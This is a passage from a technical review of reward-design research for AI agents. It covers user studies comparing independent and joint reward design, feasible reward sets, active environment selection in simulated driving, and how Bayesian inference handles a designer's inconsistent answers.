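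Every arm environment contained all the objects, but their positions varied. The arm study is therefore a useful check on the grid-world result, since no slider was irrelevant simply because its object was missing. An object far from the arm's path would still have had little influence on the plan.

In both studies, participants also rated each process on six statements about whether it was easy, fast or frustrating, whether it took fewer runs, and whether they often went back and forth between slider values. In the grid-world study, the answers agreed so closely that Ratner and colleagues averaged them into a single ease-of-use score (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.97). The close agreement also means that the score can't show whether people liked independent design because it was quick or because it was less confusing.

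### Time, regret and ease of use

Independent design did significantly better on every measure in both studies. The table gives the $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between the two processes with the remaining variation, and the $p$-value, the probability of an $F$ at least this large if the processes were equally good. The number in brackets is a rough effect size, calculated here from $F$ and the number of participants. It is the average difference between the processes divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people.

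| Measure | Grid world | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Design time | $F = 4.61$, $p = 0.04$ (0.4) | $F = 10.97$, $p < 0.01$ (0.4) |
| Regret, compared with the joint reward as written | $F = 10.32$, $p < 0.01$ (0.6) | $F = 38.66$, $p < 0.0001$ (0.8) |
| Regret, compared with IRD-augmented joint design | $F = 15.33$, $p < 0.001$ (0.7) | $F = 54.68$, $p < 0.0001$ (1.0) |
| Ease of use | $F = 33.63$, $p < 0.0001$ (1.1) | $F = 40.76$, $p < 0.0001$ (0.8) |

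Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average, had 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher on ease of use.

Independent design saved a lot of time on average, but not very consistently. If the differences followed a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.4 would mean that about one in three participants was slower with independent design. Some people probably got stuck for a long time in joint design and raised its average. The tasks were also short. Ratner and colleagues plot average times on scales that end at 800 seconds for the grid world and 600 seconds for the arm, so participants adjusted sliders for minutes, whereas engineers may tune a reward for weeks.

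The regret results are stronger, and the comparison with augmented joint design is the more informative one. In the grid world, adding inference lowered the regret of the joint rewards, as Ratner and colleagues had expected. The gap between augmented joint design and independent design was smaller, but the statistical test result was stronger. This can happen if inference mainly improves the worst joint rewards, which makes the remaining gap more even across participants. Inference therefore explains part, but not all, of independent design's advantage over the usual practice.

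In the grid world, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 for joint design to 5.49 for independent design on a seven-point scale. That is a 134% increase, so the increase for the arm must have been much smaller for the overall figure to be 84.6%. Percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1, because the same answers scored from 0 to 6 would give a grid-world increase of 233%. It is clearer to say that the grid-world rating rose by about three points out of a possible six, from well below the middle of the scale to well above it.

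### How the studies differ from real reward design

In the grid-world study, participants always did independent design first, so they had practiced with the sliders and solved the same five environments one by one before they started joint design. Ratner and colleagues think this may have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, which would make the result more convincing. They are probably right about time and regret, though tiredness could have made joint design look worse. Their view is less certain for the ratings, since a hard task may feel even harder right after an easier version of it. In the robot-arm study, the experimenters varied the order between participants because a pilot had shown strong learning effects, and independent design still did better on every measure.

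A more serious limitation is that Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired trajectory. They did this so that everyone would have the same idea of success, and they acknowledge that a real designer has to come up with the trajectory herself. Judging whether two paths match is easier than judging whether a path is good. A real designer may also change her mind about what she wants as she sees more environments. Seeing them side by side might help her stay consistent, which would be an advantage of joint design that these studies could not measure.

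The target trajectories also all came from one hidden reward, so a single set of weights was certain to reproduce them. A real designer has no guarantee that such weights exist. She might, for example, want the robot to avoid gravel only when it is carrying something fragile, but have no feature for the load. In joint design she would discover the problem while tuning, because no single weight on gravel would work in every environment. In independent design she could find a reward that worked in each environment, and the conflict would appear only when the agent tried to combine them.

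Because participants were shown the answer, the studies also don't test the designer model's assumption that slight mistakes are more common than serious ones. The participants didn't know the hidden reward, so when they couldn't match a path exactly, they had no direct way of knowing which alternative would lose the least reward and could only pick the one that looked closest. In the grid world, a path that differs from the target by one cell may lose almost no reward or a great deal, depending on the terrain in that cell.

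The joint condition was also a demanding version of joint design because it presented all five environments at once. The engineer in He and Dragan's account starts with a few scenes and adds others as the car fails in them, so she rarely has to solve everything from scratch. These studies don't show whether joint design would be easier if people added environments gradually. He and Dragan's method allows for both joint and independent design, and they cite Ratner and colleagues for the claim that independent design is less of a burden.

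Ratner and colleagues recruited all the participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They required an approval rating of at least 95% for earlier work on the site, which is some evidence of diligence but not of experience with robots. A roboticist who knows how the features interact might find the joint task less confusing, so splitting it could help less. But the moon-lander study showed that experience doesn't remove the need for trial and error.

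Ratner and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim in one version of the abstract, where they write that independent design "outperforms" joint design, than in the 2018 conference proceedings, where they write that it "compares favorably". In both versions, they add that independent design works best when the designer can divide the problem into simpler ones. The five grid worlds, each missing some of the terrains, were problems of that kind.

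## When splitting the design task helps

The main grid-world study used environments that each lacked some terrains, which should favor a designer who works on one environment at a time. Ratner and colleagues ran three more experiments with other sets of grid worlds to find out what the advantage of independent design depends on. Each experiment had 80 online participants, 20 for each set of environments. Participants did independent design first and joint design second, as in the main grid-world study.

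### Feasible reward sets

In environment A of the gravel example, every gravel cost above 2 sends the robot along the road, as the designer wants. These costs form the *feasible reward set* of A, meaning all the reward functions that produce the desired behavior there. For an environment $M$ and a desired trajectory $\xi$, Ratner and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(M, \xi) = \{\, w : d(\xi, \xi_w) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

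where $\xi_w$ is the best trajectory under $w$, $d$ is a distance between trajectories, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. They set $\epsilon$ to zero in the grid worlds, so a path had to match the desired one exactly. A single reward works everywhere only if it lies in the overlap of all the feasible sets.

The smaller an environment's feasible set, the harder the environment is and the more it reveals. Suppose again that the designer tries gravel costs at random between 0 and 10, with each road cell costing 1. If a share $p$ of these costs works, she needs $1/p$ attempts on average. An agent that initially considered all these costs equally likely then learns $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, assuming she makes no mistakes.

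For example, environment C has three routes. The first has 13 road cells, the second has six road cells and two gravel cells, and the third has one road cell and four gravel cells. The designer wants the second, which is best only if the penalty for a gravel cell is between 2.5 and 3.5 times the penalty for a road cell. Environments D and E are simpler. In D she wants five road cells rather than two gravel cells, and in E she wants two gravel cells rather than seven road cells.

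| Task | Gravel costs that work | Average attempts | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.5 to 3.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| D | above 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| E | below 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| D and E separately | a different range for each | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| D and E jointly | 2.5 to 3.5 | 10 | 3.3 |

D and E together reveal as much as C, because D rules out the low costs and E rules out the high ones. A designer who treats them separately gets this information with less than half the attempts. Splitting should therefore help most when the feasible sets are large but their overlap is small. Splitting can't make C easier, since C is a single environment.

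### Easy environments and informative ones

For their first follow-up, Ratner and colleagues sampled groups of five environments and calculated the average size of each group's feasible sets and the size of their overlap. They sorted the groups into four categories, with large or small feasible sets and a large or small overlap, and picked one group at random from each.

Participants in the independent condition spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets ($F(1,568) = 14.98$, $p < 0.0001$). The degrees of freedom are too high for the stated sample, because 80 people with five environments each would provide only 400 time measurements. The analysis presumably included other participants.

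A larger overlap also shortened the task across both design processes combined ($p < 0.01$). Overlap should matter mainly in joint design, because a designer who sees one environment at a time never has to find the overlap. In joint design alone, however, the effect was only marginal ($p = 0.11$). Independent design was faster on average ($p < 0.01$), but the researchers report no significant interaction between process and overlap for time. Splitting could plausibly save more time when the overlap is small, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

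Independent design also had lower regret overall ($F(1,163) = 19.66$, $p < 0.0001$). Regret was lower in environments with small feasible sets than in those with large ones ($F(1,163) = 38.69$, $p < 0.0001$), and lower when the sets' overlap was small ($F(1,163) = 8.1$, $p < 0.01$). It was highest when both the sets and their overlap were large, and lowest when both were small. Ratner and colleagues explain that when few rewards produce the desired behavior, the one the designer finds is likely to be close to the intended reward, and therefore to work in new environments.

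In the gravel illustration, only the overlap between the sets determines what the agent finally learns, but in the experiment the size of the individual sets had the stronger effect, possibly because people make mistakes. If a designer gets E wrong, D alone still allows any cost from 2.5 to 10, whereas an environment like C would have kept the cost within a narrow range.

Independent design's regret advantage was significant for large feasible sets ($p < 0.0001$), but smaller and not significant for small ones. Ratner and colleagues conclude that designing rewards for environments with very small feasible sets would be almost as difficult separately as jointly. Small sets also left less room for improvement because they already gave good results.

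Each category contained only one set of five environments, so some of the differences may come from peculiarities of those maps. Adding participants wouldn't solve this, because they would all see the same maps.

### How many features each environment contains

The second experiment varied how many of the five terrains were present in each environment, from two to five. Ratner and colleagues expected independent design to outperform joint design in the middle of this range and match it at both ends. With two terrains, the trade-off is trivial in either process. With all five, the designer has to consider every weight in every environment, just as in joint design.

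Only the ratios between weights affect the path, so an environment with $k$ terrains has $k - 1$ ratios to set. If the terrains are spread evenly over five environments, each slider in joint design affects $k$ of those environments.

| Terrains per environment | Ratios to set in each environment | Environments one slider affects in joint design | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | About equal |
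| 3 | 2 | 3 | Independent design better |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Independent design better |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | About equal |

A joint designer working with two terrains can correct one environment without affecting many others. When there are five terrains, each environment is a full design problem by itself, and independent design requires solving five of these problems.

The results followed the expected pattern, but the statistical support is uneven. Four feature counts and two design processes give eight averages, and so 28 pairwise comparisons. To avoid false positives, the researchers used Tukey's test, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Only the ease-of-use advantages at three terrains ($p < 0.0001$) and four terrains ($p < 0.02$) were statistically significant under this test, while the differences in time and regret were not.

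This is a strict standard, since only four of the 28 comparisons are between independent and joint design with the same number of terrains. Ratner and colleagues write that tests limited to these planned comparisons support an improvement in both time and regret, but they give no figures for those tests. So there is good evidence that people find splitting easier with three or four terrains, but weaker evidence that it makes them faster or more accurate in those cases.

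The tie at five terrains seems to conflict with the robot-arm study, where independent design did better on every measure even though every environment contained all the objects. The two results are compatible if the number of features is only a rough guide to difficulty. Almost any weight will work for an object far from the arm's path, and the size of the feasible set reflects this while the number of objects doesn't.

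### How many environments there are

For the third experiment, Ratner and colleagues started with the five environments from the main study and randomly removed or added some to get sets of three, seven and nine. They rejected additions that seemed likely to make the task trivial. They had no clear prediction, because more environments should make joint design harder but also increase the number of rewards to design separately.

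Independent design had lower regret ($F(1,161) = 9.68$, $p < 0.01$) and higher ease-of-use ratings ($F(1,161) = 20.65$, $p < 0.0001$) across sets of three, five, seven and nine environments. Design time rose with the number of environments. The time saving from independent design was clearest with five environments and was not significant at the other sizes.

Ratner and colleagues take this as a sign that splitting saves the most time with a moderate number of environments, but chance could produce the same pattern. In the main grid-world study, the average time saving was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the real saving were the same for every number of environments, a simple paired test with 20 people would detect it only about 40% of the time, so we would expect one or two significant results out of four. The researchers had also chosen the original five environments by hand, while the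 sets of other sizes involved random changes. Splitting may therefore have saved the most time with five environments because of the particular environments chosen.

If the time saving does disappear at seven and nine environments, it may be because joint designers gave up sooner. Someone who can't find a reward that works in all nine environments might accept one that works in six, which takes less time but leads to more regret. The study doesn't report how often participants stopped with some paths still wrong, so this is a guess.

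The two grid worlds described by Larian and colleagues showed that an extra environment may add no information, so it also matters which environments the designer uses. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that observes behavior in environments it chooses. If the learner can choose any transition dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, it needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether behavior in several environments determines the reward up to a constant, and extends the analysis to rewards that are linear in features. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent in a new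 environment even though the reward remains ambiguous. These results concern demonstrated behavior, but the choice of environments should matter for written rewards too, because the agent learns from the behavior those rewards produce.

### Why the average gains are smaller

Independent design had a smaller advantage over joint design in the follow-up experiments. It took 25.7% less time on average and had 43.6% less regret, compared with 51.4% and 69.8% in the main studies.

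This is probably because the maps in the main grid-world study suited independent design better. Ratner and colleagues describe the wider range in the first follow-up as "meant to balance the scales" between the two processes, and the later sets included cases where they expected a tie or had no prediction. The main figures also include the robot arm, where independent design did well, but the follow-ups do not.

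The smaller figures are a better guide for a designer who doesn't know whether her task divides well. But they are averages over conditions the researchers chose, so a different mix of conditions would have given different percentages.

### Deciding whether and how to split

The experiments support splitting when it is easy to design a reward for each environment alone but hard to find one that works for all of them. Ratner and colleagues also report no condition in which joint design was significantly better, so splitting seems to carry little risk when one reward fits every environment.

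They don't offer a way to recognize a suitable task in advance, but the definition of feasible sets suggests one. The designer, or the agent on her behalf, could draw a few hundred random rewards and plan with each in every environment. She would then check what share of them give the right behavior in each environment, $p_i$, and what share do so in all $N$ at once, $p_{\text{all}}$. For a designer who guesses at random, the expected numbers of planner runs are

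$$\text{independent: } \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad \text{joint: } \frac{N}{p_{\text{all}}}.$$

The independent total can never be higher, so whether to split depends on how much lower it is. For D and E, the independent total is 4.2 runs and the other is 20, so splitting is worthwhile. If the two totals are close, the same rewards work almost everywhere, and the designer may as well write just one.

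This test is an inference that would need checking with real designers, who learn from failed attempts. It requires little extra computation, since the agent already plans with random proxies to estimate the normalizing constant and could use the same proxies in every environment. It works poorly when there are many features, because a random reward may almost never produce the right behavior. The designer would then have to estimate how many trade-offs each environment involves.

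She also shouldn't choose environments only because they are easy. Large feasible sets with a large overlap led to the highest regret, and the remedy is probably to add environments that rule out more rewards. If she builds the environments in a simulator, she can keep each one simple by leaving out some features, but together the environments have to show how the features compare. Suppose one environment contains only road and gravel, and another only sand and mud. She can get both right without giving the agent any information about how gravel compares with sand. A third environment with gravel and sand would provide that information.

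A designer could also write one reward per group of environments instead of one per environment. With 50 environments, they could group those in which the same rewards work and let the agent combine the results. The inference allows this because the designer model for a joint reward can apply to each group, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Later uses

There appears to be no published replication of the comparison between independent and joint design, and no test of independent design on a physical robot or a real car. Ratner and colleagues hoped to study independent design outside the laboratory and thought it could help engineers design rewards for self-driving cars. They also argued that it suits robots when each round of planning or hardware testing is slow, because it should need fewer rounds of tuning. Their studies measured design time but don't report how many rounds participants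 used. Slow training also makes these tasks hard to study. Muslimani and colleagues note that most reward design tools require so much training time that interactive user studies are impractical.

*Driving with Style* (2019) describes a related approach, in which a planner for automated driving learns the weights of a linear reward from human driving instead of having experts tune them. The planner can learn different rewards for different driving environments and keeps them separate, which lets linear rewards cover more situations. A car that switches between rewards doesn't need one that fits every situation, but it has to recognize which kind of environment it is in, and it has no obvious reward to use in an unfamiliar kind.

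The closest application of independent design itself is He and Dragan's work on simplified simulated driving. In their independent mode, the designer writes a reward for only the newest environment, and the agent combines that reward with what it learned from earlier environments. They ran simulated designers in both modes, but to compare ways of choosing the next environment, not to test whether splitting the task helps.

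## Letting the agent pick the next environment: the driving studies

In both active inverse reward design and independent design, the agent doesn't choose which environments the designer looks at, and it can't learn the weight of a feature, such as lava, that appears in none of them. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing the environments actively. Ratner and colleagues leave open how to choose a good subset when there are very many environments.

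In He and Dragan's method, the agent proposes each new environment. The designer then writes a reward, either for the new environment alone or for all the environments so far. The agent decides what to ask about, as with discrete queries, but the designer answers with a complete reward, as in independent design.

### What makes an environment informative

He and Dragan have the agent propose environments that help it identify the intended reward, since an agent that knew this reward could plan well anywhere. Ideally, it would propose the environments that lead to the best behavior after deployment, but it doesn't know what it will encounter there. The agent looks only one round ahead. For each candidate environment, it calculates the information gain it expects from the designer's answer, and it proposes the environment with the highest expected gain.

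Take the robot that pays 1 for each road cell. Suppose it has concluded from earlier answers that a gravel cell costs either 2.5 or 3.5, with equal probability. It has never encountered sand, which it thinks is equally likely to cost 1 or 9. With $\beta = 1$ and a designer who chooses between two rewards, one for each route, the gains are as follows:

| Routes in the candidate environment | Information gain (bits) |
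|---|---|
| 3 gravel cells or 6 road cells (environment A again) | 0.07 |
| 2 gravel cells or 6 road cells | 0.16 |
| 3 sand cells or 12 road cells | 1.00 |
| 30 gravel cells, no other route | 0 |

The agent proposes the sand environment because it knows little about sand. Choosing environments by information gain therefore leads it toward things it hasn't encountered, provided that it has a feature for them and can find or build an environment that contains them. The agent would learn nothing from the 30 gravel cells, although they look like the hardest task, because every reward leads to the same route.

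The agent's current estimate is also most likely to fail in the sand environment. Using its average estimate of 5 for the sand penalty, the robot would take the road and lose 9 points if the true penalty is only 1. In environment A, the average estimate leads to the right route under both candidates. An environment is informative when the best plan differs between plausible rewards, so any plan the agent picks there is wrong under some of them.

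### Updating the posterior and simulating the next answer

The agent tracks its posterior with a *particle filter*, which represents it as a list of candidate weights, called particles. When the designer writes a reward, the agent computes the probability that a designer who intended each particle's weights would have written that reward. It then draws a new list from the old one in proportion to these probabilities, so candidates that fit the reward appear more often and poor ones tend to disappear.

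He and Dragan treat each answer as independent of the earlier ones, which is reasonable when the designer writes a reward only for the newest environment. But in joint mode, each new reward covers all the environments so far. After nine rounds the agent has counted the first environment nine times, which can make it more confident than the answers justify.

To calculate information gain, the agent also has to predict what the designer will write. It treats each particle in turn as the intended reward. The full method would then consider every proxy a designer with that intended reward might write, and how likely each one is. As a shortcut, He and Dragan have the simulated designer write the intended reward itself.

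The shortcut leaves out the designer's mistakes and can therefore overestimate the gain. Suppose an environment offers a choice between two gravel cells and seven road cells, and the penalty per gravel cell is either 3 or 5. With $\beta = 1$, the full calculation gives 0.41 bits and the shortcut gives 0.45. The difference is small here because the agent still uses the designer model to update after each simulated answer, so it doesn't treat the answer as certain. He and Dragan report that the shortcut worked well in their experiments.

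Even with the shortcut, the agent has to plan with every particle in every candidate environment, so 500 particles and 64 candidates require 32,000 plans per proposal. He and Dragan could run the driving simulation for hundreds of plans at once and reached about 158 plans per second, so a proposal took about four minutes. Planning one at a time, at 2.57 plans per second, would have taken about three and a half hours. They note that batch planning isn't feasible for planning problems in general.

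The 64 candidates are also a small random sample of the possible environments. If one environment in 1,000 would expose a particular fault, the agent has a 6% chance of considering one in a given round, and a 44% chance over nine rounds. A better search for candidates might therefore help with rare situations, which He and Dragan leave to future work.

### Lane merging with a simulated designer

In the driving task, the agent's car has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway with two traffic cones and two other cars, which drive at constant speed. The reward's six weighted features cover speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to cars, closeness to cones, and leaving the road. Varying the starting positions gives about 274,000 development environments. In the 91,000 deployment environments, the other cars start within a narrower range around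 the agent's car.

He and Dragan compared information gain with two other ways of choosing the next environment. One picked environments at random, and the other picked those that looked hardest, with difficulty defined as

$$\text{difficulty} = \sum_i \frac{1}{d_{\text{car } i}} + \sum_j \frac{1}{d_{\text{cone } j}},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the agent's car. All three methods started from the same environment and ran for nine rounds. Regret was measured on a relative scale, where 0 is the best possible plan in an environment and 1 is the worst.

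Choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode ($p < 0.05$). The average inferred reward also did better than the proxy the simulated designer had written. These runs all started with five or six environments (the paper gives both numbers) and used a single intended reward, so they don't show how much the advantage would vary between designers who want different things.

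In one respect, this was a harder test than the flight experiment, where the agent knew exactly how reliable the designer was. Here the simulated designer had a $\beta$ of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the agent assumed a $\beta$ of 1. The agent therefore overestimated the designer's reliability by a factor of at least ten, but still benefited from choosing the environments.

He and Dragan also measured the regret of the current posterior in each proposed environment and divided it by the average regret in deployment. This ratio was highest for information gain, so its proposals tended to be environments where the current reward failed. Some of them looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the agent's car crashed. The difficulty formula tended to repeatedly propose similar crowded scenes, and earlier rewards had probably already dealt with what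 made them hard.

### The study with robotics experts

He and Dragan then had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over Zoom. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features. They then designed rewards for their preferred style of driving in four consecutive rounds, with three methods of choosing environments and three random starting points. The order of the methods varied. Unlike the participants in the divide-and-conquer studies, the experts didn't see a target trajectory and had to decide for themselves what good driving was.

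It is unclear how much data the results rest on, and the appendix doesn't resolve this. The paper gives a total of 36 reward designs, which equals four rounds times three methods times three starting points. If each of the 14 experts had completed that set, there would have been 504 designs. If 36 is the overall total, there were only nine four-round runs, too few for each expert to have done one.

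Because the experts' intended rewards were unknown, He and Dragan couldn't calculate regret. Instead, they counted violations of seven rules:

- driving too fast
- driving below the minimum speed
- accelerating or steering too hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging

The violation count goes up by one for each rule the car breaks at each time step. Rewards designed with information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments, though the paper reports no significance test for this comparison. The count is a crude measure of driving quality, since a one-step collision adds less than several steps of speeding.

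The experts also watched the car drive under their own rewards in each proposed environment and rated its behavior on two seven-point scales. By these ratings, information gain was better than the difficulty formula at finding environments where the reward worked badly. This result from real designers supports the simulated one, although the uncertainty about the number of designs applies to it too.

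### Failures that violation checks miss

An engineer could skip the posterior and search for environments where the car breaks a rule. According to He and Dragan, this is common in industry but limits which failures the search can find. The environments that the experts rated worst included several where the car broke no rule. In three of the examples shown in the paper, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

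A rule has a fixed threshold. If the limit is one meter from another car, a car that passes at 1.1 meters doesn't break it, even if the designer finds this unacceptable. But some plausible rewards would make the car pass at 1.1 meters and others would make it wait, so information gain favors this environment. The designer then has to decide whether the time saved is worth the close pass. Similarly, tailgating breaks none of the seven rules but is usually undesirable.

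Searching for violations can also turn up environments that reveal nothing about the reward. If cones block every lane, the car hits one however the designer sets the reward weights. Some violations are also right in context, such as braking hard at the sight of an accident. He and Dragan's paper takes its examples from the highest-rated environments, so they show that information gain can find subtle failures but not how often it does.

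### Choosing environments by what a mistake would cost

Information gain has the same weakness for choosing environments as for choosing questions, since some of what the agent learns may not affect its behavior. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by expected regret instead. For each environment $M$, the agent finds the policy $\pi$ with the lowest regret on average over its posterior. It then picks the environment where even this policy does worst:

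$$M^* = \arg\max_{M}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}\left[\text{regret}(\pi; w, M)\right].$$

Suppose each of two environments would settle one yes-or-no question about the reward, but a wrong guess loses 1 point in the first and 50 in the second. If the designer never errs, both have an information gain of 1 bit, but the regret criterion favors the second. Environments with blocked roads have zero expected regret because no policy could do better there. The agent can stop querying when the highest expected regret is zero, because planning with the average reward is then optimal in every environment it can choose, even if it is still unsure about some weights.

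Kleine Buening and colleagues use demonstrations rather than written rewards, but the agent could use the same criterion with a posterior from independent design. In a maze with three goals and strips of lava, their method located all three goals after three rounds. Repeating one maze didn't reveal all three, because the expert always went to the nearest goal. Random mazes didn't either, and the expert couldn't solve some of them.

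They also tested an approximate version in continuous control tasks. The table gives performance in unseen test environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in three of the four tasks, even when the agent picked them at random. Choosing them carefully helped further in the maze and for the swimming robot, but these averages come from five and ten runs and have standard errors of up to 12 points. A designer who lacks the computing power to choose environments carefully may still get much of the benefit by using varied ones.

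In the CRED method, Tung and colleagues choose the environment together with the two trajectories a person will compare. An outer search tries different environment settings, such as where objects stand on a table. For each setting, an inner search finds the most informative pair of trajectories. The outer search uses these results to predict which settings to try next.

Tung and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated users in three domains. It learned more accurately or faster than a version that kept the environment fixed, and did better than one that drew environments at random. But random trajectories in random environments were competitive in the delivery task. These trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, which made them more varied.

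These criteria average over the answers a person might give. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead proposes choosing the feedback that is most informative in the worst case, for instance when deciding which of two environments to request a demonstration in. An environment with a small chance of a very revealing answer may do well on average but poorly in the worst case.

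### Batches of environments from use

In Liampas's follow-up to active inverse reward design, the agent stores the environments it encounters during use, rather than choosing them, until it has a batch of a fixed size. It then asks one or more questions about the batch and carries its updated posterior over to the next batch.

Liampas tested this with simulated answers in 12-by-12 grid worlds, using questions with five options. The table counts each answer in each environment separately:

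| Set-up | Answers needed to find the intended reward |
|---|---|
| One environment, as in active inverse reward design | Not found, though close to optimal behavior after about 50 |
| Batches of 5, five questions per batch | 30 |
| Batches of 5, one question per batch | 15 |
| Batches of 10, three questions per batch | 10 |

The batches therefore reduced the number of answers needed as well as the number of questions. In the three set-ups with batches, the agent had seen 10, 15 and 10 different environments by the time it found the reward. The variety of environments seems to have mattered more than the number of questions about each one.

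Liampas also tried having the simulated designer give one answer for a whole batch of environments, based for example on total reward across the batch. The posterior then never settled on one reward, perhaps partly because a single answer provides limited information, however many environments it covers.

Since the agent is already in use while it learns, Liampas added cautious planning. One planner uses the worst case at each state, as in the original inverse reward design method. The other takes the average reward of each state under the posterior and subtracts the variance, multiplied by a coefficient $c$:

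$$r_{\text{cautious}}(s) = \mathbb{E}[r(s)] - c\,\text{Var}[r(s)].$$

Of the four versions Liampas tried, subtracting the variance with $c = 1$ gave the lowest regret and left the agent most certain of its reward. But while the agent was still very unsure, its cautious plans earned much less than plans based on the average reward. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", because an agent that gives certainty too much weight may ignore its goal and stay in places it judges safe.

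Penalizing variance also penalizes the chance of a better-than-average outcome. Suppose crossing unfamiliar terrain scores either −1 or −9, with equal probability, and a familiar detour scores −12. The average for crossing is −5 and the variance is 16, so with $c = 1$ crossing gets −21 and the agent takes the detour, even though crossing scores higher under either candidate. The worst-case planner compares −9 with −12 and crosses. The right value of $c$ also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every weight doubles the average but quadruples the variance.

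### Features that nobody has defined

In another experiment, Liampas introduced features gradually over six batches, with ten answers per batch. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, or four batches. In the example he gives, new features keep appearing until the last batch. Either the last features mattered little in the test environments, or they appeared earlier in the experiment than in the example.

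The agent's candidate rewards already had weights for these features, which were new only to the environments. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier paper on CRED, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) explicitly assume that the robot knows the features. Designers often don't know all the relevant features in advance, and He and Dragan describe how to add one later. The agent measures the new feature in the behavior produced by all the earlier rewards, then recalculates its posterior with the additional weight. He and Dragan don't report an experiment with this procedure.

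The recalculation can lead the agent to misinterpret old answers. Suppose the designer wants the car to give cyclists more room, but no feature measures the distance to a cyclist. In an early environment, she accepts a reward under which the car passes too close, because no reward she could write does better. Once she adds the feature, the normalizing constant also includes rewards that would have kept the car further away. The agent then infers from her early answer that she doesn't mind the close pass. The agent could avoid this by comparing each old answer only with rewards that used the features available at the time.

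Someone also has to notice that a feature is missing. Without a feature for cyclists, the agent's candidate rewards don't differ in how they score driving around them, so the presence of cyclists doesn't make a street more informative. The agent might still propose a street with cyclists for another reason, and the designer could then see the problem and add the feature.

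## What Bayesian updating does with inconsistent answers

If nobody notices that a feature is missing, the designer's answers may seem to contradict each other. For example, she might accept a close pass on an empty street but reject the same pass beside a cyclist, when the two situations look identical to the agent. The agent can still compute a posterior, because the designer model never gives any answer a probability of zero.

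### Why answers disagree

Different weights don't always conflict. For example, the designer wrote gravel penalties of 10 for environment A and 1.5 for environment B, but both are consistent with any intended penalty between 2 and 4, so the agent has no disagreement to resolve.

The designer sometimes clicks on the wrong flight or misjudges a close call, and she would probably answer differently if the agent asked again.

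A systematic error is one the designer would repeat. She may never have noticed one of the options, or she may apply a stricter standard in some environments than in others. She may also care about something that no feature measures, in which case her answers are right and only look like errors to the agent.

Finally, the answers may come from several designers who want different things. Each of them may be answering correctly.

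The designer model assumes that answers conflict only because of slips. When they conflict for another reason, the agent still explains the conflict as one or more slips and looks for the candidate reward that makes those slips smallest.

### The same question answered both ways

Suppose the agent asks Alice twice to choose between the 8-dollar daytime flight and the 6-dollar overnight one. She picks the daytime flight the first time and the overnight flight the second. As before, the agent thinks her overnight penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 0.

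| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of both answers if the penalty is 3 | 0.197 | 0.0066 |
| Probability of both answers if the penalty is 0 | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| Average of the two | 0.151 | 0.0033 |
| Posterior probability that the penalty is 3 | 0.65 | 0.993 |

One of Alice's answers must be a slip. If the penalty is 3, picking the overnight flight lost her 1 point, and if it is 0, picking the daytime flight lost her 2. The agent favors a penalty of 3 because it implies the smaller slip, and a higher $\beta$ strengthens that preference. So the more reliable the agent believes Alice to be, the more certain it becomes that the penalty is 3 after she contradicts herself.

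With $\beta$ at 5, neither penalty explains the answers, since their joint probability is below 1% under both. To get the posterior, the agent divides each candidate's probability by the total so that the results add up to one. This keeps the ratio between the candidates but discards the information that both fit badly. To detect the misfit, the agent has to check the joint probability before normalizing.

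A person who heard both answers would probably conclude that Alice finds the flights about equally good. The agent can't conclude this because neither of its candidate penalties makes them equal. A penalty of 2 would make them equal and give the two answers a joint probability of 0.25 at any $\beta$. If the agent had started with 0, 2 and 3 as equally likely penalties, it would now give 2 a probability of 97% with $\beta$ at 5. So a contradiction on a close question is useful evidence if the list of candidates is fine enough.

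### Three environments that no single penalty fits

A finer list of candidates doesn't help when the answers together rule out every candidate. Suppose there is a third environment, C (unrelated to the three-route environment C in the discussion of feasible reward sets), in which the robot can cross one gravel cell or follow five road cells. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the road. That route is right only if the gravel penalty $g$ is above 5, but her answer in B requires $g$ to be below 4.

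Treat each answer as a choice between two routes, with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The joint probability of the three answers is

$$P(g) = \sigma(3g - 6)\;\sigma(8 - 2g)\;\sigma(g - 5).$$

| $g$ | Road in A | Gravel in B | Road in C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 3.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

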